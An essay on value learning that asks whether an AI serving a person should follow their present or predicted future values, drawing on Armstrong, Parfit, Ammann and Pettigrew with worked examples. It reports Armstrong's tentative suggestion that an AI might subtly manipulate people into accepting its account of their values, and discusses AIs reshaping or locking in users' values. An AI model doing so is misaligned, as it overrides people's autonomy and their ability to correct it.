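# Predictable moral change: whether an AI should follow the values a person has or the values the person will come to have

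## What it means to foresee a change in someone's values

People's values change over a lifetime, and some of the changes are predictable. The problem of predictable moral change is whether an AI system acting on someone's behalf should follow the values the person has now or the values the person will come to have. The two can call for opposite actions. "Values" here means what a person cares about for its own sake and judges outcomes by, which excludes passing wants and choices made in error.

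The problem arises in value learning, where an AI infers a person's values from what they say and do. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, presented value learning as an alternative to coding values directly into a machine, which is very hard. The machine instead learns values by interacting with its programmers, other people or its surroundings. If an AI can also predict how a person's values will change, it has to decide whether to follow the present values or the future ones.

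Suppose a woman values self-discipline and would think less of herself if she broke a resolution because it was hard to keep. She also expects that after an hour of severe pain she would give in and say that only relief matters. An AI is helping her write instructions for a long and painful medical treatment. Does she now want the instructions to help her hold out, or to give her relief when the time comes?

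A man believes in God and hopes he always will. He is about to leave a small religious town for a university in a large city, and an AI that has modelled him closely predicts that he will lose his faith within five years. He asks the AI to help him plan his charitable giving and his career. Should it conclude that he wants a religious life?

A 22-year-old radical wants the state to break up large fortunes, and she has an inheritance to give away. An AI predicts that at 50 she will be a conservative and will regret the gift. It is an open question whether her present values or her predicted ones should decide where the money goes.

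The three cases may need different answers, because the same thing may not be happening to all three people. The woman in pain may not be undergoing a change of values at all.

### From behaviour to values

An AI can observe a person's behaviour, but to infer their values it needs a model of how the two connect. A common model has two parts. The reward function represents what the person values by giving each action in each situation a number. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains everything about how the person chooses, including foresight, haste, bias and weakness of will. Researchers often fix the planner in advance by assuming that people take the best action available, or that they take better actions more often than worse ones, with some random noise. They then infer the reward function from behaviour. This inference goes wrong when people repeat the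 same mistake, because the AI would infer that someone who gives in to pain every time values giving in.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an AI can infer about a person's preferences if it does not know how rational she is. The person's policy, π, determines which action she takes in each state of the world. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, and the pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function there is a compatible planner, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

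A toy model of the pain case has two states (calm and pain) and two actions (persist and quit). The forecast is that she persists when calm and quits when in pain. Each of these four pairs yields that behaviour.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values changed | 1 for persisting when calm and for quitting in pain, otherwise 0 | Always takes the action with the highest reward |
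| Will failed | 1 for persisting in either state, otherwise 0 | Highest reward when calm, lowest in pain |
| Ease all along | 1 for quitting in either state, otherwise 0 | Lowest reward when calm, highest in pain |
| Perverse | −1 for persisting when calm and for quitting in pain, otherwise 0 | Always takes the action with the lowest reward |

Observing more of what she does will not show whether her values change or her will fails. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their AI perfect knowledge of the policy, so that it could predict everything the person would do, and their result still held. A forecast of behaviour, however accurate, only adds knowledge of the policy, so it cannot separate the two readings either. Yet they call for different help. When she begs for the treatment to stop, a nurse who stops it serves her if her values have changed but lets her down if her will has failed.

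Even "values changed" is a choice of description. The reward function in that row never changes; it just gives different numbers in different states. One could say that she drops one value for another when the pain starts, or that she has a single standing value, discipline in good times and relief in bad, and her behaviour is the same on both descriptions. (Other formal models let the reward function itself change over time, which becomes important once the AI can affect the change.)

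The AI also cannot guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Regret here is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the AI follows. Armstrong and Mindermann drew on an earlier theorem to show that if an AI knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

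Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, favours the wrong pairs of planner and reward function. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Some of the simplest pairs offer almost no interpretation of the person. One has a planner that ignores values. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The "values changed" row is built this way, with her forecast behaviour copied into the reward. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an AI cannot use simplicity to distinguish a value from its opposite. "Perverse" is "values changed" with the signs reversed, and "ease all along" is "will failed" with the signs reversed and a constant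 added.

An AI that favoured short explanations would thus lean towards reading every predicted shift in behaviour as a shift in values. This inference assumes that the sensible account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove. They reason that a sensible account has to describe people's errors in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full planner would need a figure for every such effect. For the disciplined woman, it would need to specify how much pain, over how long, breaks which resolutions. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the result covers only "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The conjecture still seems right for real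 people, although in a world of two states the difference in length is only a few symbols.

Even with enough data, machine learning can't pick up biases and values at the same time "without more assumptions," according to the editor's note to Armstrong in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Looking inside the agent does not remove the need for assumptions either. *Humans have no values* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The switch plays the same role as pain in the woman's case. Even when we know the agent's whole algorithm, there are three natural candidates for what it values.

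Armstrong and Mindermann close the gap with a normative assumption, a belief about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational choice, which no observation supplies. People constantly rely on such assumptions when they call one another weak-willed or confused, and they often agree, which they could not do from behaviour alone. The agreement has limits, since judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and a person's account of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out, against economists who infer preferences directly from choices, that someone who fails at an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. This removes one argument that the woman's values change under pain, but it does not establish that they stay the same.

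### Change, and what only looks like change

An AI with a perfect forecast still has to classify what it has forecast. If the woman quits while still valuing discipline, she has a lapse. Coerced behaviour resembles a lapse from outside. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, gives the example of someone who acts against their values at gunpoint, and calls this "pretend" change because the behaviour shifts while the underlying values do not. Coercion differs from a lapse in how the person judges the act. A hostage who hands over the keys thinks this is the sensible thing to do with a gun at his head, whereas a person who lapses falls short of her own standards. The woman's surrender may be coerced if a torturer inflicts the pain, and may be a lapse if an illness does.

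A discovery is a change in what someone wants that comes from learning something true. Ammann's example is a person who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because she believes there are chocolates in it. When she learns that the box is empty, she stops wanting it, but she still likes chocolate as much as before. An AI that knew the box was empty would have little reason to fetch it for her.

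Ammann sorts genuine changes of value into replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, used to eat meat, but comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who prizes courage, comes to prize compassion as well. In refinement, a person arrives at a more detailed version of a value they already hold. Clara took honesty to mean not saying false things, and later extends it to cover misleading people without literally lying. Anna's case shows that replacement can closely resemble discovery. If she had merely learned that animals feel more than she supposed, that fact would explain the change. The term "replacement" is more useful if kept for cases where one basic value gives way to another and no new fact explains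 the change.

The young radical shows why the sorting matters. The forecast that she will be a conservative at fifty gives only a label, which fits several different changes in her values. Order may replace equality among the things she cares about. She may still want equality but also have an attachment to family and place that usually outweighs it. Or she may refine her idea of fairness until it includes keeping what one has earned. If her change is a development, she will still hold the value that now moves her to give the money away, and her present and later values conflict less than the label suggests.

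Someone could object that every apparent replacement of a value is really a discovery, because a deeper, constant value always lies underneath. The radical always wanted people to live well and simply learned which policies achieve it. Ammann considers a similar explanation of how Garry comes to love poetry, which is that perhaps he only ever valued pleasure and found that poetry supplies it. She replies that one can always invent a deeper value, whatever happens, so the explanation would fit any change. It also predicts nothing, since we can't tell from "Garry seeks pleasure" whether he will take to jazz. This reply seems right against the objection as a general theory, but particular changes may still be discoveries. A rough test is whether the change would reverse if the supposed fact turned out to be false. The interest comes back if the yellow box is refilled, but it is much less clear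 what one would have to tell the fifty-year-old to make her a radical again.

Ammann's account contains a further condition that bears directly on prediction. For a change to be genuine, the person must have been able, in some relevant sense, to go another way. If the outcome was inevitable, one may say that a fixed, latent value merely unfolded. Foreseen changes might then seem not to be changes at all: the better the forecast, the stronger the case that the later value was there from the start. But a confident forecast and an inevitable outcome are different things. Ammann describes a child who hates violence and could grow into a pacifist, or into someone who wants a strong state with a monopoly of force. An observer may be unsure which because the answer exists and is hidden from view, or because it depends on what the child goes on to live through. Most forecasts about adults depend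 on circumstances too. The believer will probably lose his faith if he moves to the city, and perhaps not if he stays at home, so he can go another way even if the AI is nearly certain that he will move. (Whether a genuine change is also a legitimate one is a separate question, to which Ammann gives a separate argument.)

### Forecasting, idealising and who does the foreseeing

Forecasting means predicting which values a person will actually come to hold, whatever the cause. Idealising means working out what the person would value if they knew more, heard more arguments and understood themselves better, whether or not they ever come to hold those values. Both yield values that the person does not have yet, and "what you would come to want" can describe either, which is probably why people confuse them. Waiting shows whether a forecast was right but not whether an idealisation was, because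 the person may never learn the relevant facts, or may change for unrelated reasons.

In the pain case, the woman's predicted view clearly differs from the view she would reach on reflection. The forecast is that she will call for relief, but an hour of agony won't give her more knowledge or better arguments. For the radical, the two views may or may not differ. Over thirty years she will gain experience, but she may also take on a mortgage, grow tired and make different friends. An AI that treated her predicted conservatism as what she would think on reflection would be assuming that the causes of the change are good reasons. For the believer, the answer depends on whether university will change his views by giving him evidence or only by putting him among different people.

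It also matters whether the person foresees the change. The disciplined woman knows what pain will do to her, so she can ask the AI in advance to ignore her later pleas or to respect them. Either request expresses a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change, and gives the AI evidence of what she wants besides her behaviour. The believer expects to keep his faith, so he has left no instructions for what to do if he loses it, and the AI would be wrong to treat his silence as consent or as refusal.

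Many cases fall between full foresight and none, and Ammann draws on two philosophers to discuss them. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways that are hard, and maybe impossible, for them to anticipate fully. A couple expecting a child may know that their values will shift but have no real grasp of the new ones. An AI with data on thousands of parents might predict the direction of the shift better than they can, but a statistical prediction would not give them that grasp. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which someone sets out to acquire a value they only dimly understand, for example by working at classical music in the hope of one day loving it. Aspirants foresee the change and want it. The later value already has some standing among their present values, and an AI that served only their current tastes would get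 in their way.

If an AI foresees a change in someone's values that the person does not, it can tell them. Telling the believer would supply his missing meta-preference, but it would also be an intervention. A man who hears that he will probably lose his faith if he moves to the city may decide to stay at home, or he may begin to doubt sooner, and in either case the forecast no longer describes him.

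## The view that present values decide

On the view that present values decide, when the believer asks an AI to plan his charitable giving, the AI should plan around the faith he has now. The AI may have practical reasons to consider the forecast that he will lose his faith, but the forecast does not make his faith matter any less to him today. People often treat one another this way. Someone who helps a young socialist write a pamphlet does not tone it down just because she expects him to become more moderate.

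Parfit (1984) defended the reasoning behind this view in *Reasons and Persons*, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man lives for risk, spontaneity and strong emotion, but believes that in twenty years he will care about status, wealth and a quiet life. He could treat both sets of values as preferences under a higher rule, such as living however one chooses, and make sure he can still become respectable later. Or he could give his later values no weight.

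Parfit argued against the self-interest theory, on which a rational person gives equal weight to all their present and future desires. On this theory, the young man should not sign a radical petition that might embarrass his middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation over his whole life favours signing. He may discount his later values because they are uncertain, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thought this could not be right if some values are better justified than others, since the young man would have to give what he believes is worthless the same weight as what he believes is worthwhile. He compared values with beliefs. A person cannot sincerely assert something and add that they do not believe it, but they can add that they may one day stop believing it.

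Parfit argued that if someone can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the later view will be better justified, she has in effect changed her mind already. He was answering the objection that people may grow wiser with age and so should defer to their older selves. A young radical who thinks her fifty-year-old self will be right about property has already given up some of her radicalism. If she thinks she will merely have lost her conviction by then, the forecast gives her no reason to keep the money.

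A more sceptical person might ask why her present values should be more likely to be right than her later ones. Parfit took this question seriously, but he pointed out that if she should give weight to her later values because they may be right, she should give the same weight to the values of anyone else who is as likely to be right. Humility therefore gives her no more reason to listen to her later self than to those other people.

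The argument covers only desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. Parfit wanted above all to be a poet from the age of 7 until he was 24, then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. If an AI is choosing a house for someone who will predictably come to prefer quiet, the argument does not justify ignoring that prediction.

Parfit's argument is also about how a person should reason from their own point of view, and an AI holds neither the young man's values nor the older man's. If the AI acts as the young man's delegate, as a lawyer acts on a client's instructions, it takes on his point of view and the argument applies to it. The argument doesn't apply if the AI's job is to make his whole life go well. The view that present values decide therefore needs a further claim about what the AI is for, which Parfit's argument does not supply.

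### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, after his ideals have faded, he asks her to consent to revoking the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

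Parfit thought the wife might plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her from her promise. This would be unusual, because most people think a person can always waive a promise made to him, whatever its wording, when nothing clouds his judgement. Similarly, a general who orders an attack at dawn, and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary, can still call the attack off. But if a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may refuse however hard he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. Parfit treated extreme stress, pain and temptation in the same way.

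The middle-aged nobleman is sane and sober, so if the promise still binds his wife, Parfit reasoned, it must be because she made it to someone who is in some sense not him. On Parfit's account, memories, intentions and traits of character are an important part of what connects a person to their past, and these connections weaken over time. She can think of the man she married as an earlier self who is gone and can no longer release her from the promise, as if he had died.

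Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objected that this reasoning undermines the promise as well as the husband's power to release his wife from it. Parfit also found it plausible that people can bind only themselves, so if the later self is someone else, the young man has no right to give away the later man's inheritance. Over twenty years, the wife may also become a new self who never made the promise. Beck added that if the loss of the nobleman's ideals amounts to his death, she is his widow, and the document requires the consent of his wife. If the changes are only partial, she keeps some of her obligation, but her husband keeps many of his memories and projects, and with them some power to release her.

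Beck's objection is strong against dividing the nobleman into selves, but Parfit's argument about values does not need that division. The young nobleman can believe that the land should go to the peasants, and that he will later be wrong about this, while accepting that the later landowner will still be him. This gives him a reason to bind himself now, but his wife has a reason to hold him to it after he changes only if she agrees with his original view about the land.

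An AI in the wife's place would have the same difficulty, because the man's present values change over time. If it followed them at every moment, it would help him sign the document as a young man and help him tear it up decades later as a landowner. Keeping the promise would mean following his past values. The young radical avoids the problem because she already has her inheritance and can give it away before her values change.

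### A utility function for one person at one time

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong set out how an AI might work out what someone values at a given time and express it as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. His earlier work with Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he located preferences in people's internal models of the world. People misreport what they want and often fail to act on it, but when they knowingly lie, their thoughts differ from what they say. Armstrong therefore counts as a preference any judgement inside such a model that one thing is better than another, and he acknowledges that this is a normative assumption.

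The basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect. Someone going to the cinema might think the evening would be better with a particular friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself, the friend and little else. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly she feels.

At any moment a person is thinking about very few of the things she cares about. To learn about the rest, Armstrong proposed in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that the AI estimate how she would respond to short hypothetical events, such as a friend's question or an email, that would make her think about an issue, even if she gave no answer. The event must be brief and the first such event in a period of perhaps a week, so that it changes her as little as possible. The question can still be new to her, such as whether Neanderthals would have human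 rights if explorers found a living tribe today. Armstrong calls this a "minimum extrapolation". The AI estimates what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagined asking someone many times how much they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they shift when the question accurately describes the violin as handmade. An AI could take the average or try to judge which time of day best represents the person. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, tainting later answers. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the early answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually think their opinions improve with thought. This seems a serious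 objection to treating first reactions as the most authentic. First reactions may be good enough for pricing a violin, but the radical's first reaction to a question about inherited wealth is not obviously more her own than the view she would reach after a month.

The AI then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, and puts them on a common scale. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he was using a scale on which the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. The AI multiplies preferences about the world by their weights and adds them up. Preferences about what sort of person to be seem more fragile, so Armstrong combines them in a way that keeps the AI from sacrificing too much of any one.

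Meta-preferences change the weights. A simplified form of the rule in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier proposal of Armstrong's, is

U = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ + Σⱼ mⱼeⱼᵢ) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the score that preference *i* gives an outcome, wᵢ is the weight of that preference, mⱼ is the weight of meta-preference *j*, and eⱼᵢ is how far *j* approves or disapproves of *i*. Suppose the disciplined woman's answers give persisting a weight of 0.5 and relief a weight of 0.6. She also has a meta-preference, with weight 0.4, for being someone who keeps her resolutions. It fully approves of persisting (+1) and fully disapproves of relief (−1), so the weight of persisting rises to 0.9 and that of relief falls to 0.2. With a meta-preference weight of only 0.02, relief would still outweigh persisting. A man who does not want to worry about his weight does not therefore want to be fat, so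 the zero in the formula lets disapproval cancel a preference but not reverse it.

Strong meta-preferences can also change how preferences are combined. The procedure removes preferences that depend on factual mistakes but keeps bad values, so a cruel person gets a cruel utility function. It therefore differs from working out the person's idealised values.

Armstrong's sum also fits Parfit's argument imperfectly. Parfit gave priority to present ideals because they are judgements that can be justified, and so are more than preferences. The sum puts the nobleman's socialism and his liking for comfort on one scale. Unless his meta-preferences strongly favour socialism, comfort could outweigh it while he is still a sincere young socialist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the broader assumption that preferences adequately represent human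 values.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Charlie Steiner sympathised with the project but doubted that anyone yet knows enough to specify it in such detail. An engineer learns how water and steel behave before designing a dam. Researchers in image recognition spent a long time designing features by hand, but success eventually came from much larger models with far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner suspected that much of the difficulty is hidden in finding the partial preferences. An AI can find one only if it already interprets people as having beliefs and desires, roughly as people interpret one another. Training an AI only to predict people would push it towards lower-level physical detail, where human values do not appear.

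Armstrong replied, in the Future of Life Institute interview, that the lesson from image recognition applies where researchers can check the result. They can tell whether a program has labelled a picture correctly, but they have no list of a person's true values to compare with the AI's answer, so they cannot use more data to discover that they have oversimplified. He had added constraints by hand to avoid disasters. His reply answers the general point about hand-designed methods, but finding the partial preferences remains as hard as Steiner said. Armstrong gave the approach about a 10% chance of succeeding and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches.

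### Why fix a time, and for how long

One reason to use a person's values at a fixed time is to guard against manipulation. As *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues, if contingent facts determine a person's future values, a powerful enough AI can control those values by controlling the facts. An AI that aimed to satisfy whatever the person comes to want could make her want something easy to provide. If the standard is instead her values at a fixed time, the AI gains nothing by changing what she wants later.

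Armstrong also wants to prevent drift. Someone with inconsistent preferences might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and stop there because she notices that the next swap would take her back to mousse. Her final dessert depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects pressures of this kind to make people's preferences more consistent anyway, especially once people can modify their own minds. He would rather start from an adequate summary of what they care about now than accept whatever preferences the drift produces.

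He had earlier taken the opposite approach. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* replaced a value's present weight with its expected weight across futures in which the AI does not unduly influence the person. This was meant to capture "systematic, predictable moral change". If a man prides himself on discipline but will give up his diet once it becomes unpleasant, discipline would get a low weight from the start.

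People's preferences shift over short periods without their feeling that they have become someone else, so Armstrong suggests averaging preferences over a window of time instead of fixing them at a single instant. He admits that a short window overfits, treating momentary urges as lasting values, and that a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

If an AI averaged the disciplined woman's values over one hour in the middle of her treatment, it would find little except a desire for relief. Over a month, it would find mostly discipline. A month would be safe enough for the believer too, but a ten-year average would mix his faith with his later unbelief, and the AI would plan for a half-religious man who may never exist. The right length thus depends on which shifts are noise and which are changes in values, and the AI has to distinguish them by some means other than averaging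 before it can choose a window.

A function fixed today must apply to circumstances the person never had in mind. The nobleman's wish to give land to the peasants offers little guidance in a country that no longer has peasants. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that extending concepts to new situations is at the very centre of AI alignment. Some extensions are trivial, since a car painted a slightly different colour is still a car. But when the AI's whole picture of the world changes, it may be quite unclear how to apply the old goal.

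### The person who wants to grow

Fixing a time risks lock-in, which means holding people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. If the radical's AI still follows her values from age 22 when she is 50, it will give away money that she now wants for her children. If there are moral truths that people have yet to discover, such AIs would also preserve everyone's current moral errors. Armstrong's method does not strictly require a fixed time. He thinks an AI could keep learning as a person changes, provided that researchers can define what counts as the AI influencing what it learns. But that AI would lose the simple protection of a fixed time, and its protection would depend on the definition instead.

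Defenders of present values have a better reply, which is that wishes to change are themselves present values. Many people want to become more generous, or to change their minds when they hear a good argument. These are meta-preferences, and an AI that follows present values will act on them. The view doesn't require anyone to stay the same. It would help the nobleman keep his ideals, and it would equally help a student who goes to university hoping that it will change her. (A believer who wants to avoid sceptical arguments has a meta-preference too.)

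This reply works well for specific wishes and badly for open-ended ones. Suppose someone wants to believe whatever convinces her. Armstrong keeps his hypothetical questions short so that the AI cannot talk people into things, but her meta-preference would allow all the long chains of persuasion that this rule excludes. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, had already asked what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing become the same thing. He would therefore accept a conditional meta-preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person can meet its condition. He would also give it more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. He suggests that the wish to believe whatever is convincing might cancel itself out, because many different theories could be made to sound convincing.

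Armstrong's safeguard makes a serious change of mind about God or property as suspect as manipulation, even though such a change may take months of reading and argument and is surely part of what an open-minded person hopes for. Steiner raises another problem in his comments. People often endorse principles about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. More layers of meta-reasoning made him trust an AI less.

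Armstrong also has trouble fitting moral growth into a stable utility function. Some of what people call growth fits easily. People can gain skills and knowledge, and they can take on new commitments through jobs and alliances. Learning facts can also look like moral learning. For example, someone who wants humanity to flourish will become an anarchist if anarchism turns out to be the best way to achieve it. Other kinds of growth are harder to fit. The designers could make a person's values gradually less selfish over the years, but Armstrong feels that this would be a cheat, because everyone already knows what the final values will be and is only delaying them. If nobody knows the final values, it is hard to distinguish growth from random drift. He told the Future of Life Institute that this left "a large hole" in his proposal.

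The charge of cheating resembles Parfit's point that someone who foresees becoming wiser has already changed their mind. The charge is convincing when a person could adopt the new value today, but less so for Callard's aspirant, who hopes to love classical music one day. She knows roughly what she hopes to value, but an AI that filled her evenings with string quartets as though she already loved them would not give her what she wants. She has to learn to appreciate the music herself, and that takes time. Armstrong allows for something like this when he suggests that people might accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of continued moral learning.

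Wanting to grow is also different from wanting the AI to follow the values that result. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* treats only the second wish as a problem. An AI with a fixed utility function could help the radical develop her views for thirty years while still spending her money on her old ones. She might also want her values to match the ones the AI serves, which the AI could achieve by changing hers.

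Fixing the time at which a person's values count therefore removes the AI's reason to make them easier to please, but it can leave the AI a reason to keep them as they were. The nobleman wanted to remain a socialist, and an AI still serving that wish in his middle age might try to turn him back into one. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to rule out forcibly rewriting their values. But he also expects people to reject almost any account of their values that an AI gives them, and he tentatively suggests that the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting the account if it seems safe enough.

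## The view that later values count, alone or weighed with present ones

Suppose a believer pledges part of his income to his church for life and then loses his faith. He will spend decades making payments he no longer believes in, but if only his values at the time of the pledge count, his later objections don't matter. Some philosophers would follow his later values instead, either because reasons he can foresee having already apply to him now or because people judge their choices best in retrospect. Others give some weight to a person's values at every stage of life and add up the results.

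### Letting later values govern

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless, so a person who will have a reason to do something already has a reason to prepare for it. On his view, someone who will need to speak Italian on a trip next month has a reason to start learning it today, and that reason doesn't depend on any desire she has now.

His argument rests on what it takes to see a life as one's own. The present is only one of the times at which a person exists, and the other times are just as real. Suppose the traveller accepts in May that she will have a reason to speak Italian in June, but this does not move her at all. When June comes, the same fact about her does move her, and the only difference is that it is now present. Nagel thought she would be cut off from her own future, since she cannot fully regard the woman in June as herself.

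Applied to the believer, the argument seems to give him a reason now to leave his later self some money for secular causes. Nagel hesitated over changes of this kind. In his book he found it hard to decide about the young man, whom Parfit borrowed, who expects to exchange risk and strong emotion for status and quiet. Nagel allowed that this man might refuse his future values any claim on him. He was right to hesitate, because the traveller already agrees that being understood in Rome is worth some trouble, while the young man denies that status is worth anything. Timelessness means that a reason, if there is one, holds at every time, but it leaves open whether coming to value something is enough to create a reason. It also applies to the young man's present ideals. If they give him real reasons, those reasons will still hold when he is middle-aged and has stopped caring about them.

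If values are opinions about what is really valuable, a forecast of someone's later values is evidence, much like the opinion of a more experienced friend. By 50, for example, the radical will have seen how gifts of money turn out, which she hasn't at 22. The philosopher Pettigrew (2018) examined this idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the draft of a 2019 book, through a man called Franklin, who values health charities above educational ones and knows that by retirement he will rank them the other way round. Franklin could defer to his older self, keep his present view or move part of the way, as people do when they disagree about a fact. In each case he then acts on his present view after taking the forecast into account, so his later values have no authority of their own. This is close to Parfit's point that someone who expects to become wiser has already changed her mind. Franklin's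 method also requires a fact about whether health matters more than education, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew doubted that there is such a fact, though he accepts that some things are objectively better than others.

Elizabeth Harman identified a further weakness in retrospective approval in a 2009 paper on what she called "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. A young woman can have a child now, or wait until she can give a child a much better start in life. If she has a child now, she will love him and be glad she did not wait, because waiting would have meant having a different child. Her gladness will be entirely reasonable, but it does not show that she chose well, because it comes from an attachment that the choice created. Similarly, if the radical keeps her inheritance, she may be glad at 50 that it bought the house where her children grew up, but that is poor evidence about what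 she should do with the money at 22, when she has no house or children.

Harman thought that some reasoning of this form is sound, as when someone goes for a run because he will be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew thinks it is faulty even then, because it leaves out what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison between futures. In his example, a cafeteria offers a diner either pill A followed by lemon sorbet or pill B followed by dark chocolate ice cream. Pill A makes him love the sorbet and love the ice cream even more. Pill B makes him hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. Whichever option he picks, he will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, yet he should obviously choose pill A and the sorbet, because then he will love what he is eating.

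Krister Bykvist had made much the same comparison in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006). Suppose you know that if you marry you will come to prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will come to prefer being married. You cannot follow the advice to choose what you will later approve of, because you will come to disapprove of either choice. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating, and call choices that bring about their own approval self-reinforcing. Bykvist held that you should compare how strongly you would favour being married while married with how strongly you would favour being single while single. He held that how you would feel about a life you never lead is irrelevant.

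This comparison can handle self-frustrating choices, but under it, making someone easier to please counts in favour of a change. That is harmless when the diner picks his own pill, but much less so when an AI gives out the pills.

### Giving every self a weight

An older idea of prudence gives no single period of a person's life control over their decisions. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) described a prudent person as someone who coordinates past, present and future desires to satisfy them as well as possible. Pettigrew worked out how to do this by treating a person's successive selves as a group making a joint decision. He had been unsure for over a decade whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change his values.

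In its simplest form, the value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σₜ wₜuₜ(a)

Here uₜ(a) is how highly the self at time *t* values the outcome of action *a*, and wₜ is that self's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the future is uncertain, the person calculates this sum for each possible future and averages the results, using the probabilities she assigns today. Each later self judges only the life it actually leads, as in Bykvist's marriage case.

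Pettigrew aggregates values in this way but not beliefs. If one member of a group decides for everyone after hearing what the others believe, the others can complain if she relies on her own values, but not if she relies on her own best estimate of the facts, because they all share the aim of getting the facts right. The believer should therefore use his current probabilities when deciding what to pledge, while giving some weight to values he does not yet hold.

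The view that present values decide is the special case in which the present self has a weight of 1, and the view that later values govern gives all the weight to later selves. Pettigrew compares both to dictatorships. If the present self always decides, a person can never move away from her current values unless the change happens to serve them. If her present values count for too little, she should change them whenever the change would get her more of what she would then value.

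One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would demand more conformity than she likes. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. Suppose she rates police work at 3 now and would rate it at 10 once in the job, while she would rate conservation at 5 throughout. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α). This is higher than conservation's score whenever α is below 5/7, so police work can come out ahead even when her present self has more than half the weight.

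Pettigrew argues for using a weighted average because a fair compromise should lie no further from the selves' values than it needs to. He measures the distance between two sets of values like the distance between two points on a map, and shows that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self's values. This rules out many rival formulas but does not favour any particular weights, so an average that gives all the weight to the present self also passes the test.

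### A pledge to the church

Suppose the believer is considering a binding pledge to his church. The pledge is worth 10 to him now. It will also be worth 10 to his later self if he keeps his faith, but −6 if he loses it. Making no pledge is worth 0 to him now and later, and *p* is the probability that he loses his faith.

With equal weights, the pledge is worth 10 if he keeps his faith. If he loses it, the pledge is worth half of 10 plus half of −6, which is 2. The expected value is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. This is positive whatever *p* is, so he should make the pledge even if he is certain to lose his faith. If the later self has three quarters of the weight, the pledge is worth −2 when he loses his faith, and the expected value becomes 10 − 12*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 5/6.

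| Weight of later self | Value of the pledge | The pledge fails when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | never |
| 1/2 | 10 − 8p | never |
| 3/4 | 10 − 12p | p is above 5/6 |
| 1 | 10 − 16p | p is above 5/8 |

In general, if *w* is the weight of the later self, the total is 10 − 16wp, and the pledge fails when w × p is more than 5/8. An AI that is 90% sure the man will lose his faith should recommend the pledge if the two selves have equal weight, for a total of 2.8, and advise against it if the later self has three quarters of the weight, for a total of −0.8. A more accurate forecast would not settle the disagreement. If the later self's weight is 5/8 or less, the pledge does not fail on any forecast.

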